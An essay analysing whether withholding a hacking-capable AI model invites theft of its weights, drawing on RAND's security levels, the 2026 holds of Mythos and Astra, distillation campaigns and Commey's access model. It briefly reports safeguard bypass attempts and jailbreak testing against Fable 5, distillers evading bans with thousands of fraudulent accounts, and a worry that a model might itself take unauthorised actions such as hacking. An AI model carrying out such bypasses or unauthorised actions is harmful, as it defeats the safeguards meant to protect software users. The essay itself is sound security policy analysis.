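# The risk that a withheld AI model is stolen while the world hardens its cyber defences

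## Withheld models, stolen weights and how protection is rated

A withheld AI model is one that its developer has trained and can run but does not offer to the public. In 2026 two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, each withheld a model or slowed its release because it was dangerously good at hacking. Such a model can find unknown flaws in software and write the code that exploits them, which helps criminals as much as it helps the software's maintainers. A developer may therefore voluntarily delay general release (a "hold") so that maintainers can find and repair the flaws first.

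While a developer withholds a model, the model sits on the developer's computers as a set of very large files, which an intelligence service or a dishonest employee may copy. Whoever did so would have the capability when most defenders did not. Some people conclude that withholding a model defeats its own purpose, others that waiting is worth the danger, and others that the right length of a hold depends on how well the developer guards the files. Part of the disagreement is over facts about those files.

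### Weights and where the copies are

A trained model consists mainly of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training until the model performs well and which hold what it has learned. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), explains why a thief would target them first. A thief who has the weights gets the result of all the money spent on training, reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief then needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together. RAND estimated the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are words or pieces of words (a thousand make about 750 words). The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

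Newer models cost more to use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the withheld model Claude Mythos Preview, gives a price of $125 per million output tokens, or 12.5 cents per thousand. That is 25 times RAND's estimate, though the price may differ from the cost of running the model. Even so, making such a model costs far more than running a stolen one.

Leading models fill terabytes of storage, so a developer can make theft slow and conspicuous by capping the rate at which data leaves its sensitive systems. But a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some research ideas, as RAND's later study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out. A developer that guards its weights perfectly may therefore still lose the methods a rival could use to train a similar model.

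A developer also has more than one copy to guard. RAND distinguished five environments that need protection:

- the cluster of machines that trains the model;
- the research environment, where staff adjust and study it;
- the servers that run it for the company's own use;
- the servers that answer outside customers over a programming interface (API);
- the premises of any other organisation that runs the model independently.

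Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, but from the start it offered the model to chosen partners through its own API and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. AI developers sometimes still keep model weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research group FAR.AI. The speaker expected this habit to fade.

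Most people who use a model never have access to a copy of its weights. They send a question and receive an answer, while the weights stay where they are stored. A developer can therefore give a partner restricted access to a withheld model, over a connection the developer controls, without handing over the weights.

A hold keeps a model from general use, but the company continues to use it, and has usually begun well before the public hears of it. Anthropic explained in its *Risk Report* (February 2026) that it deployed Claude Opus 4.6, like its other leading models, internally first and externally afterwards. Mythos Preview followed the same course. By the day of the announcement, Anthropic had spent some weeks searching software with it, and many partners had used it for several weeks. The weights could therefore have been stolen before the hold was public. The risk of theft also continues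 after general release, because a company that sells a model's answers over an API still keeps the weights to itself.

### Three kinds of loss

People speak loosely of a model being "stolen" when quite different things have happened. Three of them matter for judging a hold.

Stolen access is unauthorised use of the model through the developer's systems or a partner's. A few unauthorised parties got into Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement, according to The Verge Today's *Openai daybreak security ai* (2026). An intruder can use the model only while the connection lasts. The account's safeguards (refusal training, filters, checks on who the user is) still work, and the developer can inspect the traffic. But a trusted partner's account may have fewer safeguards than a public one, because the partner needs the model to do things that look like hacking. Even this mildest loss is only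 partly reversible, because the developer can cut off access but cannot take back what the intruder has already learned about software flaws.

Distillation means training one model on another's answers so that it gains some of the other's ability. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports large-scale attempts to distil Claude models to train competing systems in authoritarian countries. The original's safeguards apply while the copier is asking it questions, and Anthropic's filters pass suspected distillation requests to a weaker model. The copy has only the safeguards that its new owner chooses to give it. A developer can block the accounts involved but can't take back the answers already collected or what a new model has learned from them. Distillation is harder while a model is withheld, because few outsiders can query it.

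Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights. The thief gets the entire model and can run it on other computers indefinitely. Filters and account checks stay behind on the developer's servers, and further training can remove the model's built-in refusals. No one can undo the loss. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cited the leaks of a Meta language model in 2023 and of a model from the French company Mistral, reported in January 2024. Neither model had been withheld because it could help hackers, so these cases show that weights can leak permanently, but not what happens when dangerous ones do.

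In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for selected defenders. Both products use the same underlying model with different safeguards around it. Because those safeguards are largely separate from the weights, a thief who copied the weights behind the public product would also have the restricted one.

RAND treated distillation as a route to the weights because its report covered mimicking a model as well as copying it. When judging a decision to withhold a model, it is better to treat the two separately, because a distilled copy is partial and takes time to train, while a thief who copies the weights has the whole model as soon as the copying finishes.

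### RAND's scale

RAND's framework is now commonly used to rate how well a developer protects its weights. It consists of a list of ways to attack, a ranking of attackers and a ranking of defences. It is based on written sources and interviews with 32 people, including government security specialists, security staff at AI companies and experts on insiders. Insiders are employees or contractors who have, or can obtain, legitimate access.

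RAND lists 38 attack routes in nine families. Many are common in computer crime, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others involve no hacking, such as bribery, extortion, having an agent apply for a job, or breaking into the building. The most extreme are armed break-in and military takeover. Attackers have already used most of these routes against real organisations. The families are largely independent of one another, so excellent software security doesn't stop a bribed engineer, and guarding the main copy of the weights doesn't help if there is a poorly protected copy elsewhere.

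RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and asked its experts to rate how feasible each route was for each class, from 1 to 5. Eight of the routes scored 1, the lowest mark, for the first three classes but higher for OC4 or OC5. A company used to worrying about criminals may never have considered those eight.

The scores apply to a single operation against an average technology company with ordinary security. An operation counts as a success if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if it falls well short of stealing them. If one attempt at a given step has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

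The security levels, SL1 to SL5, mirror the attacker classes. Each adds to the measures of the level below.

| Level | What it should stop | Separate layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | It can likely stop amateurs (OC1): hobbyists, and more experienced hackers who attack at random. | No number set |
| SL2 | It can likely stop most opportunistic professionals (OC2), who put moderate effort into an attack or aim at no one in particular. | No number set |
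| SL3 | It can likely stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3), including disgruntled employees, terrorist organisations and industrial spies. | 2 |
| SL4 | It can likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4), which include many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups. | 4 |
| SL5 | It could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5), of which there are only a handful. | 8 |

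For a withheld model, the most important distinction is between SL3, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, and SL4 and SL5, which are meant to stop states. SL4 and SL5 differ in how badly the state wants the model. SL4 covers OC4 operations, which are routine and which the leading institutions can carry out more than a hundred times a year. SL5 covers OC5 operations, the few that a major power makes its top priorities. Stealing a model could well move from OC4 to OC5 if its developer has publicly described it as too dangerous to release.

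RAND also makes a weaker claim for the highest level. It says a system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" them. RAND added that reaching SL5 was not possible in 2024 and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

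For these reasons, a security level is an estimate, and no organisation awards it. RAND offered its lists of measures as rough benchmarks and said they were not a compliance regime. Developers describe their protection in their own terms. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic claimed to protect its weights against most non-state attackers, but excluded states and sophisticated insiders from that claim.

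### The holds of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it gave restricted access to a group of large companies and open-source bodies, including Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. AWS opened a gated preview to participants on Amazon's cloud the same day (*Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser and one that had been in the security-focused system OpenBSD for 27 years. Anthropic made wider release conditional on developing safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous output, but did not promise to wait until defenders had repaired any given share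 of the flaws.

The hold on general use of this class of model lasted nine weeks. It ended on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Mythos Preview itself never went on general sale. Anthropic suspended both new models for all users three days after their release, but this was not a hold in the sense used above, because the developer had not chosen it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, and it had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it had to cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

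OpenAI's case began on 7 August. The company disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and strengthened the protection and encryption of the model's weights.

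Astra was only part of the reason for the slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) also cites an incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident, but OpenAI had still paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it hardened its research systems.

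On 1 September, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and confirmed that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. Two days later, 27 days after the first warning, it announced the release of GPT-6 Astra in its *Safety overview* (2026). Selected organisations in an access programme called Daybreak got the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow within days, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The most advanced hacking functions remained limited to a small group of testers. OpenAI said the delay was mainly due to the state of its own safeguards and security, so Astra is a looser example of a hold than Mythos Preview, which was withheld with the declared purpose of giving defenders a head start.

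In August Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which was apparently stronger than Mythos 5 and which it had no plans to release. The company told Axios, for *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release and that Model 2 was one of them. Anthropic's stated reason was therefore ordinary research practice rather than danger, but the reason makes no difference to a thief. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, so its weights have to be on working systems, with no release date to mark an end to that.

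## The case that a hold lets attackers have the capability first

The purpose of a hold is to fix an order of access, with defenders first and attackers later. The developer controls only part of that order. It can choose which defenders use the model, but a foreign intelligence service that copies the weights has chosen for itself. The argument against holding starts from there, and at its strongest it has five premises and a conclusion:

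1. The weights exist, on working computers, before the developer releases the model.
2. A model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws is worth a major operation to a state.
3. The developer cannot reliably stop such an operation.
4. A state that has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.
5. During the hold, most defenders cannot use the model.
6. Therefore a hold can reverse the intended order: a hostile state has the full capability while most of its possible victims have none of it.

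The conclusion is only that attackers can have the capability first. How worried a developer should be depends on how likely theft is during the weeks or months of the hold, and the premises include no estimate of that. They also don't include what the developer should do instead, so people who accept all of them can still disagree about policy.

### Where the argument comes from

Most of the premises are older than the holds of 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out several of them in June 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that an adversary could match years of work and vast spending by stealing one file, and could then get round any safety layers. He also wrote that once governments understood what advanced AI was worth, their intelligence agencies would do whatever it took to get into the companies that make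 it. But he was worried that China could steal a system able to do AI research by itself and use it to wipe out an American lead, not about software flaws. He thought stealing GPT-4 would do little for China.

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, objected to safety policies that concentrated on testing a model before its public release. Such tests suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but a powerful model can endanger outsiders while it is still in the developer's hands. METR also compared how far a developer can undo training, internal use and public release. Taking a model off the public API stops misuse by customers, and ending internal use stops misuse by staff. Neither step undoes the risk of theft that training creates, because the model remains worth stealing for as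 long as the developer keeps the weights.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, comes closest to describing the whole risk, but it is fiction. In it, an invented American company called OpenBrain trains a model, Agent-2, that is only a little worse than the best human hackers and can run in thousands of copies at once. OpenBrain decides not to release it yet, citing the danger, though it also wants the model for its own research. A few dozen US officials know what Agent-2 can do, and so do Chinese spies who have been inside the company for years. A month later, China steals the weights. Earlier in the story, China's leaders consider whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one, since they may get only one chance. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, but it is not evidence that such a theft would succeed. Also, the China of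 the story wants Agent-2 mainly to speed up its own AI research.

None of these three works deals with defenders who are still repairing their software when the thief gets the model. That concern arose in April 2026 with Mythos Preview. In the week of the announcement, the journalist Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that the incentives to steal Anthropic's weights "just went up significantly". Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, did not conclude that the company should have released the model. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, an essay published around the same time, calls it the first model whose capture by criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Both writers make part of the argument, but neither goes on to claim that the hold itself might backfire.

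### How well the premises stand up

Nobody disputes that the weights exist before release, but they are still there to steal afterwards, so a hold does not create the danger of theft. It changes the position of everyone else when a theft happens, because the thief's possible victims cannot yet use the same model. (Whether an early release would also make theft less likely is a separate question.)

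METR grants that keeping a dangerous model secret gives some protection. A hold meant to help defenders gives up most of that secrecy, because the developer has to tell dozens of organisations what the model can do. Anthropic had already lost the secret two weeks before the announcement, when a misconfigured content system exposed a draft blog post about Mythos, according to Platformer.

It is harder to say whether a model that is good at hacking is worth a major operation to steal. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee finds several possible motives weak. A state could not make money by selling the stolen model's answers, because the developer has more hardware and could undercut it. The weights alone reveal little about how to train the next model. Banerjee sees decent value in stealing a model that is not yet public, but mainly if it would speed up the thief's own AI research.

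A state can also get hacking help without stealing anything, by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after they started using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and writing malware. By June, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thought such models had made it pointless to debate restricting Mythos.

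If that is right, it weakens the case for a hold as much as the case against one. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026), a blog post on the restrictions, argues that the value of restricting access depends on how far Mythos is ahead of the best open model. Restriction gives defenders time if Mythos is ten times better at finding flaws, but is mostly symbolic if it is only one and a half times better. The value of the stolen weights to a hacker depends on the same lead. If open models are close behind, theft does defenders little harm, but the hold also gives them little protection. If the lead is large enough to make a hold worthwhile, it also gives a state reason to steal the weights.

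Other governments probably wanted Mythos too, since the American government wanted it enough to negotiate with a company it had blacklisted. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, and President Trump had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that by 16 April, nine days after the Mythos announcement, agencies were asking for the model and the White House was discussing terms. Even officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could harm national security in the wrong hands.

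*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that security reviews described by the Financial Times in December 2026 put both companies at or just below SL3, the level meant for stopping criminals. A company that cannot reliably stop a theft may still not suffer one, and attackers get the model first only if the theft succeeds before the hold ends. An intelligence service that began preparing on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would have had only nine weeks, whereas one with people already inside, like the spies in *AI 2027*, might have needed only the order to go ahead. The case for attackers getting the model first is therefore strongest for states that were already trying to get in.

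There is least doubt about the safeguards, which a thief can leave behind or remove.

A hold keeps the model from both criminal and state attackers, while a theft by an intelligence service gives it only to that service. Banerjee doubts that a state would publish a stolen model, because the developer could recognise it and the diplomatic consequences would be serious. Ransomware gangs would then be no better off. But possession by one hostile state alone may be bad enough. In July 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in Anthropic's statement on open-weights models that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and its security ministry. Stealing a withheld model would put the ministry in much the same position, though Amodei was not writing about theft.

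States do not always manage to keep such capabilities to themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, recalls that in 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that most experts attribute to the US National Security Agency (NSA). WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record, later used the leaked code. The NSA had kept its tools for its own operations, not to give defenders time, so the case is not a precedent for a hold. But it shows that a secret capability can pass from a capable owner to much less careful ones. A stolen model would be worse in one respect, because a leaked exploit becomes useless once the flaw is repaired, while whoever has the model can use it to look for another flaw.

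### Defenders outside the programme

The best reply is that Anthropic never withheld Mythos Preview from all defenders. About 50 organisations could use it from the start through Glasswing, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, whose software repairs reach vast numbers of people who have never had access to the model. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls it sensible to start with the largest vendors because models such as Mythos work best on software that resembles their training data, which means the major browsers, the Linux kernel and popular open-source projects. Most defenders do lack access, but they are less exposed than that suggests.

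The reply covers only people who use a partner's software and install the patches. Organisations commonly take weeks or months to install them, as Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* points out, and some schools, hospitals and utilities run old systems for which no patch exists. Other software comes from makers outside the programme. Schneier on Security lists industrial control systems, the software built into medical devices, regional banking software and older embedded systems. Mythos is probably weakest on such unfamiliar code, which limits thieves as well as defenders. But an attacker who already knows the field could supply the knowledge the model lacks and use its reasoning to probe systems that Anthropic's engineers don't know well enough to check.

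The argument is strongest when the thief is a state and the victim is a utility or a hospital with specialised software and a small technical staff. An intelligence service can employ specialists in power stations or water pumps, which few criminal gangs would bother to do. States already attack utilities and hospitals. On the day Newton wrote about Mythos, news also broke that Iran had hacked American water and energy utilities.

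Foreign governments are the other large group outside Glasswing. Most Glasswing members are American, and Just Security describes European allies as sidelined and asking why a private American company should make decisions that so affect their security. A state with the stolen weights could use them to attack a European ministry that had been unable to check its own systems with the same model first. American agencies were better placed, but their access was uneven. The NSA was already using the model while others were still asking for access.

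### The dispute over widening Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to reduce the number of organisations outside Glasswing. It proposed adding about 70 members, for a total of about 120. On 29 April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed the plan. Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that an administration official confirmed this the same night.

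Officials gave two reasons for opposing wider access. The first was security, because misuse would become more likely as more organisations could use the model. The second was computing capacity. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, the presidential adviser David Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors and that its new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to provide more. They worried that extra users would slow the government's own use of the model. Anthropic declined to comment, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

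*The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* rightly separates the government's two reasons, because in the second it was acting as a customer that did not want worse service. Neither reason was backed by a legal order, but Anthropic was fighting the government in court over the supply-chain designation and had good cause not to defy it informally as well. The expansion had not happened by 4 May.

The security reason conflicts directly with the argument about theft. The White House saw each new member as another route to misuse, but if the theft argument is right, each organisation left outside is a possible victim without the means to prepare. Both can be true. However, a new partner gets no copy of the weights, so widening the programme mainly raises the risk of stolen access and adds much less to the risk of weight theft. Anyone who worries chiefly about weight theft should therefore find adding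 70 members a fairly low-risk precaution.

The capacity reason is a bigger problem for this case. Defenders who use the model need Anthropic's computers, while a thief would supply its own. If the officials were right that Anthropic could not comfortably serve 120 organisations, a general release in April would have run into the same shortage on a far larger scale.

### Three conclusions from the same premises

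Some people would conclude that the developer should release the model sooner. Nolan reports that some security experts and software developers, especially in open source, think the world would be safer if every defender could use Mythos to find and repair flaws. Their argument is not based on the risk of theft. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) also argues for openness without mentioning stolen weights. It says restriction works only briefly and draws money and attention away from repairing systems, though it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

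An argument for early release based on the danger of theft must also compare the harm each would do. Release gives the model to every criminal for certain, in order to guard against the chance that one state has it alone. That is worthwhile only if theft is very likely or has already happened, or if criminals are about to get something just as good elsewhere.

The case for early release also assumes that the public product would give defenders the same ability a thief would have. Fable 5's filters send requests that look like cybersecurity risks to a weaker model, so honest users lack part of that ability. Removing the filters would give it to defenders, but also to every criminal. This seems to me the most serious weakness in the case for early release, because changing the release date would not remove it.

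Giving more defenders access is a smaller step from the same premises. Just Security in effect recommends it, calling for investment in the organisations least able to protect themselves and for defensive tools that reach beyond the large companies, with meaningful access for allies. The argument for this step also depends on the new members being able to act on what the model finds. Mythos finds flaws much faster than people can repair them, and the Stimson Center notes that existing repair arrangements often can't keep up with the reports they already receive. A small hospital with nobody to fix its software gains little from a list of its weaknesses. It would gain more if the company that makes its equipment had access, which suggests choosing new members by how many others depend on their software.

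The last conclusion is that developers should secure the weights before they train or withhold such a model. METR held this view before any of the 2026 cases. It also held that developers should forecast what more powerful models will be able to do and avoid building any that their precautions cannot handle. This conclusion assumes that developers can achieve good enough security in time, at a bearable cost, and before a less careful rival builds the same thing.

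Aschenbrenner thought state-proof protection would take years to build and would need the government's help. Without that protection, he warned, a developer would have to choose between pressing ahead, which would hand the technology to China, and waiting, which might lose the American lead. He was willing to accept slower research in exchange for security, since he preferred a lead that grew at 90% of its former speed to one that theft could wipe out. *Implications of the AI security gap* is more pessimistic about the slowdown, expecting state-proof security to slow research a lot, including safety research. It adds that better security is worth having even if it would not stop the most capable states.

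This advice comes late for a model that already exists. Unless the developer deletes the weights, it can only protect them better while they are already at risk, as OpenAI did with Astra.

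## The case for holding despite the danger of theft

People who favour holds start from the fact that if OpenAI had released Astra in August instead of delaying it, the weights would still have been on OpenAI's servers, within reach of the same thieves. The risk of theft therefore counts against a hold only to the extent that release would have reduced it.

Suppose that over some period theft has probability *p* if the developer holds the model and *q* if it releases it. Suppose also that theft would do damage *D* in the first case and *E* in the second. As far as theft goes, the cost of holding is then

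*pD* − *qE*

The argument that attackers may get the capability first is based only on *pD*, the expected damage from theft during a hold. If a hold doesn't change the probability of theft, it adds only *p*(*D* − *E*) to the expected damage, where *D* − *E* is the extra damage a thief can do because most defenders lack the model.

That extra damage is probably small at first. On the day of a general release, defenders have the same unrepaired software as the day before, so a thief who struck early would find much the same targets whether or not the model had been released. The extra damage grows later, because public users of a released model would find and repair flaws that nobody in the restricted programme would have looked for.

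Restricted access also reduces *D*. When Fable 5 came out, TechSpot reported that about 150 organisations had used the preview since April and found more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. They had presumably not fixed all of them, but each fix protects the organisation from a thief with the weights as well as from ordinary criminals.

A rule requiring prompt release would not eliminate unreleased models either. Anthropic never planned to sell Model 2, which its staff use every day. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks it would be "extremely bad" if someone stole that model, but it would have existed under any policy on holding models back.

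### What release adds

Releasing the model also gives access to attackers who don't steal the weights. If those attackers would do damage *M*, holding the model is worthwhile whenever *M* is greater than *pD* − *qE*, ignoring what ordinary users lose by waiting. *M* depends on how easily attackers can get round a public model's safeguards, take over other people's accounts or distil the model.

Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards at length before releasing the model. An outside bug bounty, which rewards people for finding weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. A universal jailbreak is a method that lets someone use a model as if it had no safeguards. However, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent them completely. It aims instead to make them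 so slow and expensive that it can catch the user before they do much harm.

The American government cut this experiment short when it barred foreign nationals from the model three days after launch. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic played down the bypass that prompted the order. Someone had essentially asked Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration found a few minor flaws that were already known, and Anthropic found that other public models could detect them too. But the company repeated that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and it described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Even by Anthropic's own account, then, general release gives a very large number of people the chance to look for a way around the model's safeguards, and withholding the model denies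 nearly all of them that chance.

Attackers can also work from inside an honest customer's account. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's second risk report, the company had seen intruders use a customer's compromised account or API key to attack that customer. It caught several of them only by looking across many requests over time. A hold does not rule out stolen access, as Mythos Preview showed, but 150 organisations have far fewer passwords and keys that could be stolen than the general public.

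### The distillation advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes them calling distillation the "critical core" of how the companies develop models.

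A company that wants to distil a public model can afford billions of tokens. At Fable 5's list price of $50 per million output tokens, a billion would cost $50,000. Getting accounts that the developer will not close is therefore a bigger obstacle than money, and most of the published evidence is about accounts.

The agencies listed which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The companies allegedly spread millions of requests over different accounts and platforms. In February, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of similar conduct. Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers large-scale AI model theft operations* puts the totals at about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which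 a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic said that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned.

These accusations come from a rival government and a commercial competitor, and China's embassy in Washington had denied earlier ones, according to TechRadar. Distillation is also an ordinary technique. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Google distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and that outside researchers commonly distil the big companies' models. A large volume of questions therefore proves little by itself. The false accounts are stronger evidence, because a customer with permission would not need them.

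The case for withholding a model depends partly on how much of its hacking ability passes to a copy trained on its outputs. Anthropic tested this by training base models, which have had only the first stage of training, on records of its own models' work for customers. Two defences that shorten or paraphrase a model's visible reasoning clearly reduced the copies' gains in coding and cyber-offence, so some of that ability does pass to copies when the defences are absent. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it obtains at least about 10,000 transcripts and the copy improves at tasks the company considers high-risk. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic applied the newer defence only to Fable 5 and called its protection "not yet highly robust" against deliberate bypass.

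Withholding a model only delays distillation, because copiers can start once the model goes on sale. What they can copy then depends on the public product's filters.

Distillation is much better documented publicly than weight theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though some weights had leaked. This favours the hold, since release increases the better-documented danger. But the comparison is a little unfair, because distillation leaves records of millions of requests on the developer's own systems, while a successful spy tries not to leave any trace.

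### One thief or many users

Theft gives the model to one capable actor, which may well keep it secret, while release gives some version of it to everyone. How much this difference matters depends on what the thief and everyone else could have obtained anyway. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, expresses this in a simple mathematical model.

In Commey's model, each group obtains an adequate substitute for a restricted AI model at a constant rate *λ* per year. The rate covers every route, including theft, distillation, access bought through intermediaries and rival companies' models. The probability that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*). Immediate release adds this same share of the model's usefulness to what the group could expect to have by then without it.

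In the baseline, Commey assumes a rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, an average wait of just over a year, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, an average wait of about 17 months. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other route, so their rate is close to zero. The table gives the formula's results for the nine weeks that Anthropic withheld this class of model and for a full year.

| Group | Assumed rate per year | Share added by release, at nine weeks | Share added by release, at one year |
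|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 85% | 39% |
| Ordinary defenders | 0.70 | 89% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | about 0 | about 100% | about 100% |

The last column shows the critics' case. After a year, many of the sophisticated adversaries would have found a substitute anyway, so release helps defenders more than it helps those adversaries. Commey proves that, in this model, restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes at a higher rate than defenders do. Over nine weeks, however, the two groups' access hardly differs, and release would give nearly the whole capability to attackers who had no other way of getting it. Defenders therefore lose little ground to states during a short hold, which also keeps the capability from many weaker attackers. A long hold is much harder to justify on these assumptions.

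The rates are illustrative, and Commey does not conclude that either policy is generally better. Commey also compares restriction with publishing the weights, after which a capable user can remove the safeguards. With a release like Fable 5's, over a connection the developer controls, the rate for opportunistic attackers would be much lower than 100%.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5's filters limited how much its release helped attackers. In its September 2026 threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people responsible used its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and a Mythos-class model appeared in only one case, of illicit distillation. Fable 5 was on sale for only about two of those nine months, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it noticed. Still, the claim that release helps many attackers is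 much stronger for a model without good filters.

### Whether a hold makes theft more likely

A hold might also change the probability of theft, so that *p* and *q* differ. It could lower it, because a withheld model needs fewer copies. To serve the public, a developer must load the weights onto enough machines to answer everybody, and every site has its own technicians and network connections. Anthropic said in its August report that attackers gain more ways in as new computing sites open, because the providers that run them are not equally good at security. The company needs new sites for its other models in any case, but it can keep a withheld model's weights out of the weaker ones. That is harder to do with a popular product when capacity is short.

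A smaller service is also easier to monitor. A public service that produced a trillion tokens a day would send out roughly four terabytes of text, about as much data as the weights of a large model. A thief could hide a slow leak of the weights in that traffic more easily than in the answers to 150 partners, and the developer of a withheld model can set a lower limit on outgoing data.

A hold can also limit how many staff use the model. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay its latest model by six weeks and restrict employees' use of it in the meantime, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic was worried about misuse and that the model itself might take unauthorised actions, such as hacking. The restriction may still help against theft, because a spy has fewer employees to bribe and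 fewer accounts to hijack. According to thezvi, Anthropic had also started Model 2 with a limited internal deployment in places with better controls.

A developer gets these advantages only if it uses them. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through several clouds from the start, so withholding the model reduced its exposure to theft much less than it could have.

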